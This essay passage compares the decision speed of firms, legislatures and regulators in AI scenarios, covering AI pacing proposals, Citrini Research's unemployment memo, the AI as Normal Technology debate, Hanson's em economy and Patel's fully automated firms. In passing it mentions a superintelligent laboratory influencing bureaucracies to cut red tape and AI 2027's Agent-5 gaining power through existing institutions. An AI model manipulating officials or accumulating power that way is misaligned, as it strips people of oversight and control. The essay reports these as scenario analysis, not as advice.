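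A monitoring programme that began in November 2026 would deliver its equipment between late 2027 and late 2028. That is late for an intelligence explosion in 2027, but the equipment might still be useful if something else had slowed the laboratories.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the US could take alone, without waiting for China. They are meant to be taken in order, starting with a mandatory temporary pause. Lifland and his co-authors think that the government could already require pacing with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time".

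A reader of the AI Futures Project's post replied that the legislative process is incompatible with such timelines. The two claims can both be true, because setup time starts once somebody has given the order, and the reader was talking about how long it takes to get that order. A president might find a quicker route in existing law, at the risk of a lawsuit, but a pause by statute needs the votes of a few hundred legislators, like any other bill.

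Kokotajlo made his case on 30 September in testimony to the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In November the group made a smaller request, for verified disclosures of how companies divide up their computing power, which it called a promising first step toward pacing. Eight days later it published a plan to pace AI by reallocating that computing power. A disclosure rule is far easier to pass than a treaty. If Congress took a year to pass one, it would become law in November 2027.

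## "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis": fast companies and a slow legislature

Congress plays little part in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, because a president can act on a laboratory through a contract or an emergency order. A story about mass unemployment, such as Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), has to give Congress a bigger part, since only Congress can approve money for people who have lost their jobs. Citrini Research, an investment analysis firm founded by James van Geelen (Financial Express, *Who is Alap Shah?*), wrote the piece from an idea by the investor Alap Shah, whom it credits as co-author. The piece was published on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated 30 June 2028, with a preface calling it "a scenario, not a prediction".

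In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak. The technology works as well as its makers hoped. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, do the work of office staff, so companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less and cut staff too. Losses spread to private lenders and life insurers, and may reach the $13 trillion mortgage market next.

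By June 2028, the best agents in the scenario are much smarter than almost all people at almost everything, so it continues past the arrival of AGI. Citrini Research gives no multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, so readers have to measure the damage from a slow decision in rounds of layoffs rather than years of research.

### How fast the companies move

Companies in the memo start more slowly than its reputation suggests. In late 2025 coding tools improve so much that one good developer can copy the core of a mid-priced business program within weeks. But companies have already set their 2026 software budgets, and their purchasing departments don't consider the new tools until the mid-year review, six to nine months later. Some layoffs begin earlier in 2026.

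After that the pace picks up. In the summer, a purchasing manager at a Fortune 500 company tells a supplier that he has talked to OpenAI about replacing the supplier's product, and gets a 30% discount. In October ServiceNow, which charges per user, reports weaker growth because its customers have cut staff and cancelled their licences. It also announces a 15% cut in its own workforce. Early in 2027 an open-source shopping agent appears, and within weeks every major AI assistant has something similar. Dozens of new delivery apps take business from DoorDash. Commissions for home buyers' agents in big cities fall from 2.5–3% to under 1%.

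The scenario's figures are milder than its prose. ServiceNow's new business still grows by 14%, down from 23%. Mastercard's revenue is still up 6% in early 2027, at what Citrini Research calls the point of no return. The purchasing manager renews the contract with his old supplier. Corporate buyers have mostly kept their suppliers, but they have learned that they could switch, which takes much less time than switching and is enough to push prices down.

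In the memo, private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, are very slow to mark down their loans to software businesses that AI has made much less valuable. They lower the stated value from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, while comparable listed companies trade at levels that imply 50. An AI could work out the right figure in a minute, but the managers delay because an honest figure would hurt them. This is probably the memo's best-reasoned account of delay, since a better computer wouldn't change that motive.

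### How fast the government moves

| Measure | When | Who decides | Position on 30 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules for life insurers that hold private loans | November 2027 | State insurance regulators, including New York's and Iowa's | Regulators have begun to tighten the rules |
| Emergency meeting on monetary policy | November 2027 | The Federal Reserve | No decision mentioned |
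| "Transition Economy Act": payments to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing power that runs AI | No date | Congress | Still a proposal |
| "Shared AI Prosperity Act": a public claim on the returns from AI, with dividends for households | No date | Congress | Still a proposal, with lobbyists campaigning against it |
| Rescue of states that depend on income tax | No date | Presumably Congress | The parties disagree over whom to help |

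Neither of the two invented Acts passes. Citrini Research's memo is also inconsistent about how quickly the government noticed the problem. Near the end, the administration "to its credit" understood early that the lost jobs wouldn't come back, but in the opening, the government is only starting to consider proposals.

State insurance regulators act faster than any other public body, and they make the crisis worse. Software loans start to default in the third quarter of 2027, and by November the regulators are changing the rules, which forces insurers to raise money or sell assets in a market that has already begun to seize up. Acting six months later might have done less harm.

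The Federal Reserve also reacts at once, holding an emergency meeting in the month of the crash. It can lower interest rates, which helps lenders and borrowers but doesn't make it worthwhile to employ a product manager for $180,000 a year when an agent does the job for $200 a month. Only Congress can send money to workers who lose their jobs to agents.

New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, the most since April 2020. If Congress learns of the problem from that number, it has gone nine months to a year without a binding decision by the date of the memo, a little longer than the companies took to act on the new coding tools. The companies go on to make further decisions to cut, each round of cuts paying for the next, while Congress has still not made its first.

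### Reasons for the delay in Congress

Citrini Research gives most space to partisan conflict. The right calls payments to households Marxism and warns that a tax on computing power would hand the lead in AI to China. The left suspects that the AI companies would write the tax to suit themselves. Some legislators worry about the deficit, and others remember the harm that early austerity did after the 2008 crisis. This constraint is well reasoned, because legislators with very capable AI assistants would still need a majority to pass a law.

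In the memo, the coming presidential election also deepens the divide, but it could just as easily narrow it. With unemployment at 10.2%, government cheques would be very popular, and both parties would want credit for them.

Falling tax revenue is a weaker explanation for Congress's delay. Federal receipts in early 2028 are 12% below projections, because most of the government's revenue comes from taxes on people's pay. Citrini Research concedes that the US can't run out of a currency it prints, and that Washington accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during COVID. But it argues that everybody expected the pandemic to end, whereas these jobs are gone for good. This explains why a permanent programme would be hard to agree on, but not why Congress can't pay displaced workers for a year while it argues. Congress approved temporary aid within weeks in 2020, yet nobody in the memo suggests doing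 so again. The revenue problem is much worse for the states, which can't print money and mostly have to balance their budgets.

The diagnosis is slow at first because well-paid people who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters, so spending holds up and official statistics look normal. That delay comes before Congress knows of the problem, so it isn't part of Congress's decision tempo. AI could shorten the delay by reading payroll and card data every day, but it would help less in judging whether the jobs will come back, because no dataset from 2027 can settle that. Still, most of the quarrels in the memo are about the remedy and who should pay for it, and senators who call a payment Marxist have usually understood its purpose.

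"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" otherwise assumes that government will be slow because it has been slow before. It says, "Policy response has always lagged economic reality", even though its whole point is that past patterns have stopped holding for companies. The final pages present time as the main problem and say AI moves faster than "institutions can adapt", without giving a further reason. By then, AI agents do research projects lasting many weeks, yet nobody at the Treasury or in Congress seems to use them. The agents could draft both Acts in an afternoon and estimate the effect on every congressional district, which would at least remove a common excuse for putting off the vote.

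The fastest help in the memo is unemployment insurance, which starts to pay as soon as people lose their jobs. It needs no new vote because Congress set it up decades ago, but it is designed for people who will soon find similar work. Congress could also prepare for long-lasting job losses in advance. American law already adds extra weeks of benefits by formula when a state's unemployment is high enough, and a similar formula could cover those losses.

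### Why so little stops the companies

Boards, legal departments and committees that approve suppliers normally slow a company's decisions, much as a legislature slows a government's. In the memo, boards appear only to demand faster action. Citrini Research attributes this to fear. In its scenario, software companies have lost 40–60% of their market value, so the firms that AI threatens most adopt it most aggressively.

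Money is the other cause. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. It saves

(100 − 70) − (20 − 5) = 15,

or $15 million a year, so every month of hesitation costs the company $1.25 million. Executives see that loss in their own accounts. When Congress hesitates, the cost falls mostly on other people, at least until the election.

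Unlike a legislator, a chief executive can also act alone. It is fairer to compare Congress with all the companies together, because Citrini Research presents each company's cuts as rational and the combined result as a catastrophe. Nobody in the memo gets them to hold back, and it is hard to imagine who could. If the companies had to agree on a common policy, they would be at least as slow as Congress.

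The memo doesn't mention unions, but this matters little in the US. Few office workers in private companies belong to one, and the federal rule on mass layoffs generally requires only 60 days' notice from large employers. A version set in Germany, where employers must negotiate large layoffs with works councils, would need to explain how companies could cut jobs so quickly.

Contracts are a more serious omission. Large companies often buy software for several years at a time, so one that cuts 15% of its staff in the first year may have to keep paying for licenses it no longer needs. Citrini Research admits that the in-house programs don't handle every unusual case. Somebody still has to check the replacement's security, move the data and take responsibility if it fails. The memo skips these steps. An agent could speed them up, but a cautious manager might drag them out for a year. Narayanan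 and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the general case for slow adoption.

The speed is hardest to believe where a company or its customers need somebody else's permission. The AI agents that replace estate agents have access to the industry's shared listings database, which brokers control and have good reason to guard. Shopping agents avoid card fees by paying in digital currencies, which merchants must agree to accept. Driverless vehicles have begun to take the delivery jobs that laid-off office workers fell back on, which requires permits from states and perhaps cities. Officials have apparently granted these permits without much trouble, though they can't agree on an unemployment payment.

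### The sell-off and the replies

Investors reacted to the scenario within one trading day. On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to Kanchwala's *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". IBM's shares fell 13%, their worst day since 2000, and DoorDash's fell 6.6%, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, which also cited uncertainty over American trade policy as a cause. One of DoorDash's founders said that the ground was shifting under the industry's feet and that the industry would have to adapt.

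Investors were already frightened and software shares were already falling when the memo gave them an explanation. A fund of these shares dropped 4.8% on the Monday, bringing its decline since September to about 35%, according to Financial Express. It had therefore fallen roughly 32% before that day.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that companies would move later. Its analyst Frank Flight found little sign in current employment figures and adoption trends that office work was about to collapse (*Citadel Securities Challenges Citrini's 'Global Intelligence Crisis' Thesis*, 2026). In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarized the firm's view as that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomics. Figures from early 2026 are good evidence against an immediate collapse but weaker evidence about 2027, because the statistics in the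 memo also look healthy until late. If Flight is right about the pace, Congress could take its nine months and still act in time. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, moved the date in the title seven years later, which leaves time for two presidential elections.

Other critics thought the crash wouldn't follow even if companies moved fast. Josh Barro, a journalist, wrote in *Good Things Are Good* that a crash caused by too much productivity growth "makes little sense". Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* keeps the premise and format but reaches the opposite conclusion.

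A reader on a forum thought *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* left out massive deflation. Citrini Research does mention a deflationary spiral in the memo, but doesn't work out what happens to prices when office work becomes nearly free. Falling prices would make fixed debts harder to repay, which the same reader thought the memo got right. They would also let a government create money for payments to households with much less risk of inflation, which would weaken the case against the payments and give Congress even less excuse for waiting.

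Van Geelen emphasized speed, warning that people aren't prepared for how dramatic the change will be or how quickly it will come (Fortune, 2026).

Shah told Bloomberg TV that he had expected a small market reaction, according to Financial Express. His forecast was milder than the memo's scenario. He thought AI could cut white-collar employment by 5% over the following 18 months, to August 2027. In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, so this would be a loss of about 2.5% of total employment, far too little to push unemployment above 10%. But the memo also assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. At that ratio, Shah's forecast would still reduce discretionary spending by 7.5–10%.

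He also wanted governments to consider taxing the windfall gains from AI, a tax similar to the one his fictional Congress can't pass. The memo ends by telling readers that it is still February 2026 and society has time to be proactive, so it depicts a slow legislature partly to urge the real one to act sooner. A tax passed early would be in place before receipts fell, but legislators would have to vote for it while unemployment was low and shares in the companies paying it were the most popular on the market.

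## "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics: institutions that set the pace for everyone

In Citrini Research's memo, companies replace office staff within a year or two while Congress argues. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead expects firms, hospitals and households to change about as slowly as governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

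"AI as Normal Technology" is not a scenario and has no dated decisions whose speed could be measured, but it gives more causes of slowness than most scenarios do. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues ask what 2027 will look like, as they often do, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because they think people and institutions could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

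### From methods to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to everyday life into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models come first, then a code editor built on them, then individuals making simple apps with the editor. Much later, each person might have software tailored to them.

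Faster research speeds up only the first stage, and each later stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. On this view, most of a laboratory's research during an agency's 60-day review doesn't affect the public until somebody turns it into a product and customers learn to use it, so the agency can still intervene at either point.

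### Hospitals, cars and factories

Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models fail in ways their makers don't foresee. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

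A capable AI reviewer might have noticed that flaw in an afternoon, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for auditing models to improve. Self-driving cars are better evidence for long delays. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, and it did no damage when it lost. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better cars drive more and collect more data, but this took over two decades because companies couldn't safely put many unproven cars on the road.

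For less dangerous uses, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Paul David's history of electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Owners gained little from electrifying an existing factory until they redesigned the building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

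An AI as good as the best engineers could have proposed the new layout decades earlier, and an owner who believed it would have skipped years of trial and error. He would still have had an old building to pay for and workers to retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI would have to learn it separately inside each firm. Better AI would only partly remove this delay. Learning about people also takes experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI run these on a large scale.

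Their best public example, air traffic control, came later, in the newsletter they renamed AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. The system still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernising it has become obvious. Better equipment has long existed, so a cleverer inventor wouldn't help much.

### Why no gap opens

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does a year of research in a week, and the White House is months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect research to go that fast. Even if it did, hospital purchasing committees, the FDA, insurers and customers who don't want to change how they work would still slow the adoption of OpenBrain's products. A slow government would matter less, because the company's customers would be slow too.

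Regulators can also quickly stop a company that needs a licence. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this doesn't always work. Regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Rules for AI could also come too late if people adopted it very quickly for consequential tasks, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of this. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. In *AI 2027*, fear of China is behind several of the White House's fastest decisions, so the essay doesn't address some of the cases where a reply to the scenario would matter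 most.

### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to arise where people use AI, so they want regulators to focus on uses, sector by sector. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls or licences to build it. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. If only a few companies could build strong models, a flaw in one model would also affect everyone who relied on it.

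Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, hire technical experts and help defenders adopt AI. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, though more cautiously, and they accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

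Resilience suits slow institutions because they can do much of the work beforehand. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators took about five weeks to approve circuit breakers for individual shares. These pause trading automatically when a price moves too sharply, so no official has to decide anything during a crash. But regulators have to know in advance what to measure, and an AI's intentions are harder to measure than a share price.

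The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes joint control of chips, would be nonproliferation on a very large scale. It would concentrate power for little benefit if AI is a normal technology, but promoting open models could be disastrous if superintelligence is close. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise between nonproliferation and promoting open models would work, and suggest that governments start with measures that help in either case.

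### "The most aggressive" adopters

The AI Futures Project responded in the summer of 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander wrote. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, millions of dollars, technicians and training sessions to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to open a website. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander, a doctor himself, finds the figure believable. He and a growing number of colleagues ask AI whether they have missed anything in a treatment plan. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

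This is a problem for any account in which institutions set the pace. A hospital that spends a year deciding whether to allow chatbots may find that its doctors have been using them all along, so the delay hasn't slowed adoption. An AI that works like a knowledgeable assistant needs little integration, unlike the statistical tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's list. But doctors who type their own plans into a chatbot still make the decision. Factory owners who put electric motors into old buildings had also adopted the technology, and most of the gains came later, when they reorganised their factories.

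Companies can also be careless. Alexander points out that the social network X released an untested update of its AI, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar examples, such as the Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, but they count these as low-stakes uses.

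The AI Futures Project also argues that only a few institutions need to adopt AI quickly, which in its scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models. The Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, while in *AI 2027* the department's big purchases begin in late 2026.

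The argument is strongest for the laboratories. When a company uses its own model to do research, the inventor, the product team and the customer are all part of the same company, and no regulator has to approve the purchase. The argument is weaker for other delays, which Alexander expects a laboratory with superintelligence to overcome, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That assumes officials would go along with a very clever AI, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

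Alexander replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that a better AI might need less time. A reader who teaches motorcycling objected that beginners make the right movements without being taught, which suggests that evolution had prepared them. Developers would still have to convince a regulator that a fast-learning AI was safe. Teenagers get their licences after a short test because examiners have a century of experience with human drivers.

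Alexander also argues against waiting for evidence. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" noted that very bad outcomes are rare. Alexander puts Narayanan and Kapoor close to the base-raters. The comparison is partly unfair, because they want governments to prepare before harm occurs, but it fits better with their view that an AI takeover is too speculative to justify restrictions now. If a problem doubles every few days, an agency that waits for proof will have little time left to act.

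The AI Futures Project nonetheless regards Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because both groups want transparency from AI companies, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

### Doctors, again

Narayanan and Kapoor said in September 2025 that the reply mostly didn't engage with their argument. They distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but it can't make them use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day, according to the newsletter.

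They also dispute how widely doctors use AI. The American Medical Association found that a majority use it, but its figure includes the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is about a sixth of Alexander's 76%, too large a gap for timing to explain. The surveys probably used different questions, and one may have counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot. Both are also old by now. The 12% is a little more informative, because it describes a specific use and can be compared with the previous year's figure.

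Alexander treated self-improving AI as the main disagreement and was surprised that the essay said so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they admit in a newsletter footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

They also have some evidence about how reliable scenario writers are. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted the development of AI with what they call eerie accuracy, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded on a podcast. This is only one essay, but if the pattern holds, the depiction of the laboratory in *AI 2027* deserves more trust than that of the White House.

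### Common ground, and 2026

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with Kokotajlo and Lifland among its co-authors. They agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. According to an abstract of the statement, they expect AI to max out existing benchmarks by about 2028 but to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The *AI 2027* side still expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research.

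The statement therefore leaves open how long the normal period will last. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, before the end of the period in which the statement predicts routine failures. Plan A would have governments impose a slower pace by treaty, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary institutions already impose one.

In May 2026 the Knight Institute published another essay on the "normal technology" side, *AI as Social Technology*. In it, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. That fits Alexander's remark about red tape, but it fits *AI 2027* less well, because Agent-5 gains power largely through existing institutions. On the other side, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that people like the 2025 essay mainly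 because they want it to be true, which might explain its popularity but has no bearing on whether it is right.

AI researchers' own forecasts also leave a lot of room for delay. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, cite a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, was 2116. The difference is

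2116 − 2047 = 69 years,

which looks like strong support for Narayanan and Kapoor. But the second date had been 2164 in the previous survey, and a forecast that moves by 48 years between surveys is a weak guide to anything.

### What the adoption figures show

Firms have adopted AI steadily. In the US Census survey, about 18% of firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. This is half a percentage point a month. If the pace stays the same, half of all firms will use AI after another

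(50 − 22) / 0.5 = 56 months,

or in early 2031. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, and such a curve through the same two figures reaches half around the end of 2029. Both estimates rest on two rounded numbers eight months apart.

A few years is much less than the forty years that electrification took, but the survey counts a firm that uses AI a little the same as one that has reorganised around it. It may also miss employees who use chatbots without telling the managers who answer it. The figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of firms better than Citrini Research's, though they can't rule out a sudden acceleration next year.

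Inside a laboratory the change was much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and writing code is only part of research, so the figure doesn't mean that research went five times faster. But Anthropic handed over most of one important task in little more than a year, as the AI Futures Project would expect of a laboratory.

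*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test for telling the two futures apart. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies, and if it overwhelms them within months, it has broken that pattern. The Census figures currently fit the first case, but they could do so right up to an intelligence explosion, because they cover firms in general and the explosion would begin in a handful of laboratories. At the current rate, the share of American firms using AI would grow by about four percentage points between January and September 2027, while OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 3 to 50.

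## Scenarios in which firms and states hand decisions to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold AI to their own pace. Other writers have imagined firms and governments speeding up because they stop waiting for people to decide. The most detailed of these scenarios was published six years before ChatGPT.

### An economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. An em has the original person's mental habits, but it can run faster or slower and make exact copies of itself. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Instead, AI has advanced while nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Much of his account still applies to AI, because the fast institutions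 he describes mostly need minds that people can copy and speed up.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulations are cheap and applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out the rest. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

In Hanson's scenario, the typical working em is a "kilo-em", which thinks a thousand times faster than a person. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era lasts a year or two. Hanson bases the doubling time partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new goods, and partly on history. He told Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* that the economy started doubling at least 50 times faster whenever one age gave way to the next, as when farming replaced foraging. A world economy that grows by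 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years, so a fifty-fold speedup would cut the doubling time to nearly five months. Getting it down to a few weeks requires either a much bigger jump or the argument about factories.

At the speed of a kilo-em, the invented agency with the 60-day review would finish in

60 × 24 / 1,000 = 1.44 hours.

A legislature of kilo-ems, brain emulations that run a thousand times faster than humans, would take about 17 and a half hours to pass a law that takes a human legislature two years. If the economy doubles every three weeks, a kilo-em lives through about 57 years between doublings, compared with 23 years for a person in an economy growing at 3%. Change would feel slower to ems than it does to us, because their thinking has sped up more than the economy has. Human legislators would still need two years, and the era might be over by then.

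The cost of running an em rises in proportion to how fast it thinks. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered people who imagined a million excellent ems researching AI at a million times human speed and making three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second. He pointed out that these ems would do the work of at least a trillion people, and that the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

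Firms therefore limit who runs fast, and managers run faster than most of their staff. Suppose a manager runs eight times as fast as her eight subordinates (Hanson expects speeds to cluster about a factor of eight apart). In every hour of their time, she can give each of them an hour of hers. If a question takes her an hour to think through, her subordinate waits seven and a half minutes. But she costs as much as all eight subordinates together, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if waiting and confusion cost the firm a great deal.

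In an online discussion, a commenter doubted that fast managers would help. He compared a firm of 256 workers and 64 line bosses at human speed, under a chief executive at 21 times human speed, with a firm of 16 workers, four line bosses and a chief executive, all running at 16 times human speed. If one em at human speed costs one unit, the first firm costs 256 + 64 + 21 = 341 and the second 21 × 16 = 336. Both would decide very quickly and do the same amount of work, but the second has only 21 minds to coordinate. The objection looks right for work that a few people can do one step after another, but weaker for jobs that need hundreds of different specialists.

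### Auctions, betting markets and fast rulers

Ems crowd into a few big city-states, partly because they think so fast that even signals travelling at the speed of light seem slow to them. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Hanson puts the limit for a comfortable virtual meeting at about that distance. A kilo-em in Washington who asked one in San Francisco a question would experience a wait of at least 26 seconds for the answer, so a government that spans a continent would be awkward to run at that speed.

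In Hanson's scenario, cities replace much of their committee work with auctions and markets. A city can hold a combinatorial auction instead of asking a zoning board. Bidders state what they would pay for different packages, such as a floor of a building with its power and cooling, and a computer finds the combination of bids with the highest total value.

Firms and governments can also consult decision markets, in which speculators bet on what will happen if the institution makes a particular choice. For example, a firm deciding whether to replace its chief executive could compare the price of its shares in two markets, one conditional on his leaving and the other on his staying. The exchange cancels all bets in the market whose condition isn't met. If the price is higher in the first market, speculators expect the firm to be worth more without him. The firm can then act without reports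 or meetings, but it has to agree beforehand to follow the price, or the board will want to discuss the decision. Hanson thinks cities in fierce competition may make that commitment.

Strong central rulers also become more feasible. A ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with "spurs", copies of a trusted em that do one short task and then end or retire. He can also reassure sceptics without publishing his secrets. He and a sceptic each send a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe", where the ruler's copy lays out the evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. A leader today might spend weeks briefing legislators to give them the same reassurance.

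Elections are harder, because if each em had one vote, a rich em could copy itself into a majority. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed could work, though it would require intrusive monitoring. The weights would differ enormously, and a city could not wait for the slowest ems to vote. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for them as a ten-billionth of human speed, at which they would experience a two-year era as about six thousandths of a second.

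Politics would still cause delays in Hanson's scenario. He expects shifting coalitions of "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, to dominate the politics of firms and cities and make change difficult. Thinking faster wouldn't make a clan more willing to give up a rule it profits from.

Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, like retirees. They can't earn wages, but they own assets, so their wealth grows quickly even as their share of the world's total falls. Hanson thinks ems would probably leave them alone, because we rarely rob or kill our own retirees, and he recommends mixing human and em institutions. Human legislatures might go on making laws for humans, but they would have little hope of governing ems, who would experience a human official's one-minute pause as nearly 17 hours.

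### One chief executive, many copies

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described a faster kind of company in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The company's workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a person can. Patel is only 25% sure that this description is roughly right.

His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and relies on middle managers, filtered reports and dashboards. An "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would set every product's strategy, review every code change and handle all negotiations. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would keep absorbing what the copies learned and send out new specialised ones.

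Today, when a support worker notices that customers are abandoning a product, the information passes through several layers of management and loses detail at each one. The chief executive asks for an analysis, calls a meeting and sends a decision back down, where some people misunderstand it and others quietly resist. In Patel's firm, the AI copy that talks to customers uses the models' internal code, rather than a memo, to pass on what it has seen. The central model simulates its options, and the copies that carry out the decision already agree with it. Hiring and training take almost no time, because adding another expert requires only the computing power to run it.

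A firm could plan a thousand strategies overnight, but it would still have to wait to find out whether customers buy the product. Patel, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, thinks that profit and loss will remain a slower check on the firm's internal planning, and that a company that grows too large risks losing touch with reality.

Mega-Sundar would also need permission from outsiders. Patel imagines it simulating how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, would respond if Google bought eBay. The simulation might keep Google from attempting a merger that the FTC would block. But if Google went ahead, the FTC's lawyers would still need weeks or months to review the deal, unless the FTC had its own AI and trusted it.

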